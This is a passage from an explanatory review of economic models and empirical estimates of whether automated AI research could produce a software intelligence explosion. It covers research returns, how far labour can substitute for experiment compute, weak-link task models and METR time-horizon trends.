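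The pace of progress with fixed chips is probably above 0.09 and below the historical rate, but there is no good measurement in between. The 0.09 figure is probably too low because a company whose stock of chips stops growing can still train very large models. It keeps every advantage that existing inventions have at that size, and it would also look for new inventions suited to that size. The historical rate is probably too high because part of that progress came from moving to ever larger scales, which would stop. Forethought adds that each new scale may have offered researchers a fresh supply of easy discoveries, which would also stop.

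#### Cheaper models and better models

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the quantity that the loop requires. It tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with models whose weights are public. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), or 1.17 log points. The main weakness is that the figure comes from a small group of models over about a year and a half.

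Raw prices have fallen much faster, by factors of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, but these declines can't be put directly into the formula because they also reflect better hardware and changes in pricing. Some of the decline also comes from developers using more computing power in training to get a small model that is cheap to run, which isn't pure software progress. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, making a model 10 times cheaper to run this way takes 10 to 100 times as much computing power in training. With a fixed stock of chips, the extra training would leave less computing power for other uses.

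The fastest of the usable estimates comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines many tests into a single capability scale to compare models that never took the same test. On this scale, software alone doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, a roughly sixfold increase each year. The method includes recent models and new abilities that a single fixed test would miss, but the estimate depends on how the scale relates capability to computing power.

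On that scale, software accounted for 52% of the growth in capability and computing power for the rest. Calculating this split requires knowing how much computing power developers used to train each model. If outsiders overestimate computing power more for recent models than for older ones, they attribute some software gains to hardware, and their efficiency estimates are too low.

### Four rates and one denominator

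To show how much the choice of efficiency measure matters, the table uses a fixed growth rate for research effort of 0.86 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.4. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown at roughly this rate since late 2022. The last two columns use the formula from the previous section, with λ = 0.5 and a starting pace at which A would double in one month.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth, log points a year | Doubling time | r | Time to 1,000 times the starting A | Singularity |
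|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, only gains independent of scale | 0.09 | 7.7 years | 0.10 | in effect never | never |
| Computer vision, training | 0.92 | 9 months | 1.07 | 8.9 months | 44 months |
| Language models, running costs | 1.17 | 7.1 months | 1.36 | 6.5 months | 11 months |
| Language models, combined benchmarks | 1.79 (ln 6) | 4.6 months | 2.08 | 4.6 months | 5.5 months |

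*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a baseline of 1.07, which happens to match the second row. The paper also gets an estimate of 0.92 by averaging several measures.

With this denominator, r exceeds one if efficiency doubles in less than 9.7 months. The interval around the standard historical estimate runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to values of r from 2.15 down to 0.68. Even if the study's method is sound, its results are therefore consistent with progress either fading or accelerating sharply.

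The lower three rows are all on the same side of the threshold. Among them, the time to a thousandfold gain varies by a factor of two, and the time to the singularity varies by a factor of eight. In the top row, which is on the other side, the first doubling of A still takes about six months, because the starting pace is the same, but the second takes ten years.

### Who and what counts as research effort

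The denominator, growth in research staff, is equally disputable. OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year after the release of ChatGPT, and headcount across AI laboratories grew by about 0.88. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 0.21 log points (23%) a year. With efficiency growth of 0.92, using this broader count would raise r from 1.07 to 4.4.

Neither count is obviously right. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of a new field grow faster because they start from a small base. AI companies also use ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a way of passing information around the layers of a network, which came to language models from computer vision. A count limited to one company, or to papers about language, leaves out the people who did that work. If the number of people left out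 grew more slowly than the number counted, the estimate of r is too low. But including all of computer vision would add many researchers whose work never helped language models.

The estimates also cover different periods. The 0.92 figure for computer vision covers 2012 to 2022, while 0.86 describes hiring after ChatGPT. The estimate of running costs covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing an older efficiency trend by recent hiring growth underestimates r if research effort used to grow more slowly.

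Measuring research effort by headcount also assumes that all researchers contribute equally. A company that more than doubles its staff every year may have to hire less experienced people, or it may attract the best people from universities. If average quality fell by 10% a year, effective research effort would grow by about 0.75 log points a year instead of 0.86, and r would rise from 1.07 to 1.22. Economists often try to correct for quality by dividing research spending by wages, but this doesn't fully solve the problem if the latest hire contributes less than the average researcher.

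The larger difficulty for new estimates is that AI already does some of the research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Staff numbers were a reasonable proxy for research effort when AI contributed little, but from 2026 onwards they leave out a large and rapidly growing input. Estimates that ignore AI's contribution will undercount research effort and make r look too high. This error would be largest in the years that are most informative about automated research.

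#### Counting the computers

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and its growth has been faster than the growth in staff. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, using OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Let α be the weight of labour in research effort, as in Davidson and Houlden's equation R = L^α · C^(1−α). The growth of research effort is then a weighted average:

growth rate of R = α · (growth rate of L) + (1−α) · (growth rate of C)

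In a competitive market, the weight of each input should equal its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing was 59% of the two combined. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company, raises this to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use 67%, which makes α, the weight on staff, about one third. With staff growing at 0.85 log points a year and computing at 1.3, research effort grows at 1.15.

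They estimate efficiency growth at 1.1. Counting only staff as research input would give an r (λ/β) of 1.29, but adding computing power to the denominator lowers it to 0.96, just below the threshold of one. If the stock of chips is fixed, the value to compare with one is αλ/β, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. With α at one third, that value is 0.32.

The same correction applies to the estimates from paper counts, if papers are a fair proxy for total research effort. The median for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and its interval becomes 0.36 to 1.07. All three of Ho and Whitfill's medians are then below one. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a similar correction, but with α set to one half. Using one third instead lowers their central value to 0.8, which makes three years of progress in one year less likely than not.

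The relative weight given to labour and experiments is probably the most consequential choice in the estimation. It rests on one company's spending shares, from a period when human researchers were scarce and expensive, and on an equation that assumes more labour can always make up for some missing experiments. Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could design better experiments, catch errors before running them and stop failed runs early. Software progress can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. An experiment that has to grow with the largest models may need as much compute as before.

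### Experiments instead of more statistics

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. The inputs are proxies, the output is often a single average rate, and staff and computing power grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation was developed for economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated research could multiply them by orders of magnitude. They argue that controlled experiments are now the best way to learn more, and propose several.

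An experiment could measure how much of software progress comes from better data by training old and new algorithms on the same data, then changing the data while keeping the algorithm fixed. Historical comparisons mix the effects of data and algorithms because new models usually differ from old ones in both. If most of the gain came from data, a larger AI workforce might not reproduce it, particularly if the data came from human experts. But AI systems can filter data, check it and generate new problems, so this result would lower the estimated chance of an intelligence explosion without ruling one out.

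Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many useful innovations they find. In the historical record, the company with the most computing power may also have the best staff and the most promising ideas, and random assignment would separate their effects. The result would replace the spending share in the calculation above with a direct measurement of how much progress depends on computing power.

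Another proposed experiment would test whether the algorithms that do best in small training runs also do best in large ones. If they usually do, a company with a fixed stock of chips can search using little compute and save its large runs for the best candidates. If they don't, the company has to search at full scale, and computing power limits progress much more tightly. The experiment would also show which of the gains in the scale-dependence debate are still achievable with a fixed stock of chips.

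None of these would measure r in one step. A trial lasting a few months can show how the pace of research responds to more resources, but A hardly changes in that time. The trial therefore reveals little about β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find and can be measured only over many doublings of A. An experiment that varied the number of researchers, or the number of AI copies doing research, could still estimate λ. Combining that estimate with a historical value of the ratio would give β, and therefore the difference λ − β, which can't be calculated from historical data alone.

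The main practical obstacle is cost, because a test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as the largest training runs. Only a few companies could run one. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the question completely, since even an accurate measurement can be used in a flawed model.

Better records from the same companies would also help. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on AI research. They say that estimating r properly requires knowing how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. With that breakdown, researchers would no longer have to infer α from a single year's budget or leave AI labour out of the denominator.

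## Substitution between researchers and computing power for experiments

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) divides its estimates of r by three to allow for experiments. This correction assumes that labour can replace experiments to one particular degree. The correction eventually disappears as labour replaces experiments more easily. If labour replaces them less easily than assumed, even a very high r is not enough for a software intelligence explosion.

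### A formula with two inputs

Let L stand for thinking labour, from people or from AI, and let C now stand for computing power for experiments alone. Economists usually combine two inputs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

R = (γC^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

C and L are multiples of their starting amounts, so C, L and R all begin at one. The weight γ is the percentage by which R rises at the start when C rises by 1%. It equals 1−α in Davidson and Houlden's formula.

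The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how a cost-minimising company responds to prices. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses σ percent more of it per researcher. At σ = 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Between zero and one, extra labour raises R, but only up to a cap if C stays fixed. At σ = 1, the formula becomes C^γ·L^(1−γ), and R can grow without limit as L increases, even if C stays fixed. Above one, labour could produce some research without any experiments.

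*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also uses σ, but mainly to measure substitution between research tasks, and it leaves out experiments.

### Three conditions and a jump

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth when AI does the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Their result follows from one quantity, labour's share of the sum inside the brackets:

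s = (1−γ)L^ρ / (γC^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)

A 1% rise in A raises L by 1% and R by s percent. The growth rate of A therefore changes by λs − β percent, so progress accelerates whenever λs > β.

The share s starts at 1−γ. What happens to it as L grows depends on σ:

| σ | Where s ends up | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | 1−γ | (1−γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | 0 | β < 0 |

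If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier, and a fixed staff of human researchers would produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this "fairly implausible".

With Davidson and Houlden's central values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25, and equal weights on labour and experiments), the first two conditions hold and the third fails. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.99 therefore turns an explosion into a permanent slowdown. The middle condition, which Ho and Whitfill's division by three relies on, applies only when σ is exactly 1.

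### What the jump means over a finite range

The conditions describe what happens after labour has grown without limit. To see how soon the differences appear, hold C at one, set γ to 0.5 and increase L. If σ is below one, R approaches 0.5^(1/ρ):

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
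| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 23 | 290 | about 520,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1.05 | 3.3 | 42 | 3,100 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | no limit |

How far σ is below one matters much more than the mere fact that it is below one. At σ = 0.5, ten times as much labour achieves most of the available gain. At σ = 0.95, the gain is also capped, but even a million times as much labour leaves it far below the cap.

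The caps are very sensitive to γ. Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on computing power lowers the cap at σ = 0.83 from 32 to 7.6, and the cap at σ = 0.95 from 520,000 to 2,200. These caps limit research effort, R, while the pace of progress depends on R^λ. With λ at 0.6, a cap of 32 on effort allows progress to become at most eight times as fast.

The next table shows the results of putting the formula into the feedback loop, with Davidson and Houlden's central values and a starting pace at which A would double in one month. Labour grows in proportion to A.

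| σ | A when growth stops accelerating | Time to 1,000 times the starting A | Time to a trillion times | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the start | 18 months | about 320 years | never |
| 0.67 | 2 times | 14 months | about 210 years | never |
| 0.83 | 5.4 times | 11 months | 63 years | never |
| 0.95 | 600 times | 8.9 months | 4.9 years | never |
| 1 | never stops | 8.4 months | 22 months | 29 months |
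| 1.05 | never stops | 8.0 months | 14 months | 14 months |

As with r, crossing the threshold removes the singularity and barely changes the wait for a thousandfold gain.

This table overstates how fast progress would be at low values of σ, though, because every row starts at the same pace. If AI multiplies research labour by a thousand when it takes over, the immediate speed-up (R^λ) is about 8 at σ = 1, 4.1 at σ = 0.83 and 2.2 at σ = 0.67. The jump also uses up much of what labour can contribute, so growth then slows from the first day for every σ below one in the table, including 0.95. A σ slightly below one therefore still allows a large burst of progress, but most of it would come from the initial jump.

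### Borrowing a value from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that limited computing power will probably stop a software intelligence explosion early. Of the software fields it compares, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress, each at about three to four times a year. The article treats this as evidence that experiments matter, but acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show how hard experiments are to replace. It adds that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without any dramatic acceleration.

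Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ in AI research, so it used Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI concludes that at this value an explosion would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

The formula supports that conclusion over a wide range of values. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, s falls from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time A has grown tenfold. Acceleration therefore ends before that point unless λ/β is above about 3.7, which is higher than almost all the central estimates of r. However, "fizzle out" has to mean that growth stops accelerating, because A keeps rising.

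Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). He had heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15 (equivalent to σ from 0.45 to 0.87), and he gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research.

One objection is that the economic studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This objection applies just as much to estimates of σ above one, so it widens the uncertainty without raising the estimate.

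σ also tends to be higher in studies that cover longer periods. Davidson cites Jones's hypothesis that a factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well at first, but its owners eventually find methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But some of that reorganisation would itself need experiments, which don't get faster just because the researchers do.

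The economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher in a company were as good as its best one. The company is hypothetical, but the manufacturing data leave out this kind of improvement.

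Davidson puts the most weight on two other arguments. The first is that there are several routes to better AI, such as better experiment design, better data and better software around a finished model, and researchers can choose whichever needs the least computing power. The second is that the economic estimates imply caps that seem too low to him. He considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited talent could improve every part of the process and run smaller experiments.

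AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less optimistic. They expected experiments to hold progress back even with abundant AI labour, although they listed many of the same ways to save computing power. They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. If those guesses were upper limits on the pace of progress, σ would be between 0.5 and 0.81, assuming equal weights and λ = 1.

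Davidson's argument from caps also depends on λ. He applies the formula directly to the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. A cap of 30 on the pace then requires a σ of about 0.83. If λ is 0.6, the same cap requires a σ of about 0.89.

His best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, which would mean computing power matters little early on and a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

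### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed number with one from AI companies. If a company minimises its costs, the formula implies:

ln(C/L) = σ·ln(w/q) + a constant

Here w is the wage and q is the price of computing power (r in the paper). The slope of the line relating computing power per employee to relative prices therefore estimates σ. The paper assembles 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and assumes that AI did none of the research labour in that period. It gives each company its own constant, so permanent differences between companies don't affect the slope.

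The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when calculated by simulation. At that value, labour easily substitutes for experiments, and the condition for an explosion is λ > β.

They then changed one assumption. Perhaps researchers don't need a certain amount of computing power but a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu define that number as:

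E = x·C/T

T is the computing power used to train frontier models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn enough from a run a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. With E in place of C, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even with the larger standard error, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.72.

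#### How the same data give opposite answers

Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by the square of the change in relative price, so σ is 2.

Now suppose the company's largest training run also became a thousand times bigger. Relative to wages, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much as one the size of the old largest run, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. A hundredfold price rise has reduced use only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

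In both readings, the company's spending shifted from salaries to computing power. If the input is computing power, the company bought more of it as it got cheaper. If the input is experiments, the company kept paying for them as they got more expensive because it couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu also ran several variations:

| Version | σ with computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
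|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row predicts each company's costs from skilled workers' wages in the surrounding area, to guard against reverse causation. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of the variations as qualitatively similar, which is true for near-frontier experiments. But in the first column, one change in how they calculated prices moved σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Under the long-run conditions, a σ of 0.89 rules out an explosion. With equal weights, the cap at that value is about 325, which would still leave room for a great deal of acceleration.

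#### What the data can support

The weakest data series is computing power for research. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. A change in the true ratio over time would distort their results, but an error in its level would not, because the constant term absorbs it.

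The assumption is especially problematic for near-frontier experiments. It fixes C/T at one third, so the number of experiments never changes and all the variation in E/L comes from hiring. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

The 2024 figure may be wrong even for OpenAI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 10% of the company's research and development computing that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. That makes the ratio of experiments to training nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu used one to three, although the categories may not match exactly.

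The other series have problems too. Headcounts include operations and product staff. Many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is a constant share of total pay, although much of the pay at these companies is equity. They also had to guess which chips each company used each year.

A deeper problem is that companies also bought computing power because larger models worked better, which has nothing to do with replacing researchers. The regression with computing power attributes that growth to falling prices, which raises the estimate of σ. Controlling for training compute is supposed to fix this, but research compute is calculated as training compute divided by three, so the control contains the quantity it is meant to help explain.

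Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive". The two estimates are best read as consequences of different assumptions about what an experiment is, and they don't show which assumption is correct.

### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

Forethought argues that if experiments only have to reach a fixed level of capability, doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles the number a company can run, so labour and experiments grow together and neither limits the other. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, better algorithms don't increase the number a company can run.

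In intermediate cases, the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A^κ, with κ between zero and one. When σ is below one, R eventually grows only as fast as the scarcer input, so an explosion requires κλ > β. This condition reduces to Whitfill and Wu's β < 0 when κ is zero, and to λ > β when κ is one. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, κ has to exceed 0.42, so each tenfold gain in A must let researchers learn as much from runs more than about 2.6 times smaller. That would require Whitfill and Wu's x to rise, but they treat it as fixed.

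Forethought argues that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the human research workforce grew greatly over the same period, which could have hidden some slowdown. The world total may also be the wrong measure. In the comments on a repost, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader points out that a company whose budget grows can keep spending half of it on runs a thousandth of full size. Davidson replied that he thought companies had scaled their largest runs faster than their total computing power, but wasn't confident.

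Another reader argued that history contradicts a low σ for raw computing power. The reader estimated that computing power for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour grew by three or four. If the two were hard to substitute, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but they spent a growing share. Davidson accepted this as a reason to put σ above 0.83 when the input is raw computing power. He thought the argument was much weaker for near-frontier experiments, since their number hasn't grown.

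The same reader imagines a company with OpenAI's chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be odd for the benefit of better researchers to stop at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one. OpenAI's researchers ask for more computing power, which suggests that experiments already limit them, while the aliens might not have time to use all the computing power they had.

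### How well small runs predict large ones

According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a crux of the debate is whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Josephson's team found, roughly, that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. That would make κ small for the most important discoveries.

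Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses more direct evidence from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3×10^16. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's group estimates overall progress in the main training stage at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

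A company that judged the Transformer by its smallest runs would have badly underestimated it, but would still have picked the right design, because the Transformer was already ahead at 10^15 operations. By comparing the two runs, the company could also have seen that the lead grew fourfold as computing power grew thirtyfold. Small experiments can therefore reveal a gain that depends on scale. They mislead when an idea looks useless in small runs and works only in large ones, which was not the case for the Transformer.

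The experiments were also far below frontier scale. They used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTM, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Epoch AI adds that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to gains from scale and easier to explain by better data. It considers the compute-bottleneck argument suggestive, but the evidence for it shaky and the net effect on the chance of an intelligence explosion unclear.

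Cunningham and colleagues propose ways to measure σ more directly. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers probably couldn't answer precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ, because with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises R by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if σ is 1 and 47% if σ is 2.58.

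Their other suggestion is an experiment that randomly assigns labour and computing power to teams. This is expensive with people but cheaper with AI labour, the amount of which can also be varied over a much wider range. Increasing AI labour a thousandfold while keeping the budget for experiments fixed would multiply R by 2 if σ is 0.5, by 32 if σ is 1 and by 330 if σ is 2.58. Those outcomes would be easy to distinguish even after the losses from working in parallel, provided that the AI systems could do all of the researchers' work.

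## How much research AI can do, and how fast that share grows

Most of the equations so far assume that AI can do all of a researcher's work, which it can't yet do. Task models instead divide research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and interpreting results, and let AI do only some of them. People do the rest, and progress needs every task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

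In these models, σ measures substitution between tasks instead of between researchers and experiments. As before, if σ is below one, total output stays finite even when output on some tasks is unlimited. Economists call the tasks that limit the total "weak links".

### Full automation and weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas. If people still do some essential tasks, those tasks take up a growing share of costs and eventually limit growth, however fast machines improve at everything else. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

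Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how tight the constraint is for the American economy, using a σ of 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If AI in this way took over half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

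Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates also suggest that the number of automated tasks matters more than how well machines do them. If automation had stopped in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the economy gained by shifting tasks from people to machines. These results depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the difference between machines' and people's rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

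Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which machines automate research along with other activities. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they set at 0.5% a year. If machines take over every task at a finite date, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, either outcome is possible.

When machines improve at the pace of private business, growth looks the same in all three futures for 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. When all machines improve as fast as computers have, full automation makes income infinite around 2060. Growth in this fast scenario is 13% a year by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and expects at least 30%, because automation will come earlier.

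### What a permanent human share allows

In AI research, suppose people have to do a share h of the tasks forever, while AI labour on all the other tasks is unlimited. Compared with what the same people would achieve without AI, research effort can then never rise by more than a factor of

h^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share that stays human | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
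| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 2,200 | 45 million |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

When σ is zero and 1% of tasks stay human, the whole hundredfold gain comes from people spending all their time on that 1% instead of spreading it over every task. At higher values of σ, abundant AI output on the other 99% also makes up for part of the shortage of human work.

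With λ at 0.5, a ten-thousandfold rise in research effort speeds up progress only a hundredfold at any given level of A. Once R has reached its limit, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so growth slows. It returns to its original rate no later than when A has risen by a factor equal to the limit raised to the power r. With r at 1.07 and humans doing 1% of tasks, that happens by the time A has risen 140-fold at σ = 0, 19,000-fold at σ = 0.5 and 310,000-fold at σ = 0.61.

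A permanent human share of any size therefore rules out a singularity, but a 1% share still allows a very large acceleration unless σ is close to zero.

"Never fully automated" can also mean, more weakly, that people always have something left to do but their share of the work keeps shrinking towards zero. The limit on R then keeps rising, and if it rises fast enough, a singularity is possible again.

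### Efficiency and capability both have to improve

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli works out how fast the share of tasks AI can do must grow. Capability is that share, 1−h, and efficiency, A, now applies only to the tasks AI can do. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips that run AI researchers, C, stay fixed. Total AI labour is C·A, measured in human-researcher equivalents.

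If a company assigns its people and chips to tasks as well as possible, two limits apply to research effort:

- the total-labour limit: R ≤ L + C·A
- the human-task limit: R ≤ L·h^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives the following values of R, as multiples of what the people would achieve alone:

| | 1,000 AI researchers per person | 1 million AI researchers per person |
|---|---|---|
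| AI can do 90% of tasks | 207 | 363 |
| AI can do 99% of tasks | 960 | 92,000 |

When AI can do 90% of tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour less than doubles research effort (R), because people are the bottleneck on the other 10%. Raising the automated share to 99% without that increase takes R to 960, close to the limit of 1,001 set by total labour. Automating still more tasks would only spread the same AI workers more thinly. Increasing AI labour a thousandfold and raising the automated share to 99% together multiply R by more than 400.

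Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) derives a way to tell how close research is to the limit set by human tasks. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, that share falls and spending on people approaches the whole budget. A company whose payroll takes a rising share of research spending while its AI gets cheaper is probably approaching the limit.

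Now let A rise. AI labour grows in proportion to it, so the total-labour limit eventually does too. Tadepalli assumes that the human share falls as a power of A, so that h is proportional to A^(−m), which makes the human-task limit grow as A^(m/(1−σ)). In the long run R follows whichever limit grows more slowly. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios exceed one:

r_E = λ/β

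r_C = λm / ((1−σ)β)

The efficiency ratio, r_E, is the r of the basic feedback loop. The capability ratio, r_C, is the number of times the human-task limit doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If both exceed one, A reaches infinity at a finite date even though people never run out of tasks. If either is below one, growth eventually slows, whatever the value of the other.

Tadepalli's paper uses different symbols: α for the share of tasks AI can do, ν for efficiency, and A for a general level of technology. Measuring technology by efficiency makes ν and A the same, and m is then the paper's μ divided by its η.

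The model treats a task as either possible for AI or not. Doing a task better once it is possible counts as efficiency, so research judgement much better than any person's would show up in r_E, not r_C. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out explosions driven by superhuman research judgement.

### From task lengths to a capability ratio

Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07, as already discussed. The share of tasks that AI can do is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses task length instead.

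METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human share, h, is then the fraction of working hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon.

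To get from a longer horizon to a smaller h, we need to know how quickly long tasks thin out. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon removes 60% of the remaining human work, whether it goes from one day to two or from one year to two. The capability ratio then takes five steps:

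1. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is 1.93 log points a year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that and larger training runs for the rest, which leaves 0.89 with a fixed stock of chips.
3. Multiplying by k gives the rate at which the human share shrinks, 1.16 log points a year. About 31% of it is left after twelve months.
4. Dividing by 1−σ, with σ at 0.61, gives the growth rate of the human-task limit, 2.97.
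5. Dividing by the growth of research effort, 0.86, gives an r_C of 3.45.

The evidence for k is thin. The estimate uses 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That is close to the length of the longest task, so any further progress in capability concerns tasks longer than almost all of those in the sample.

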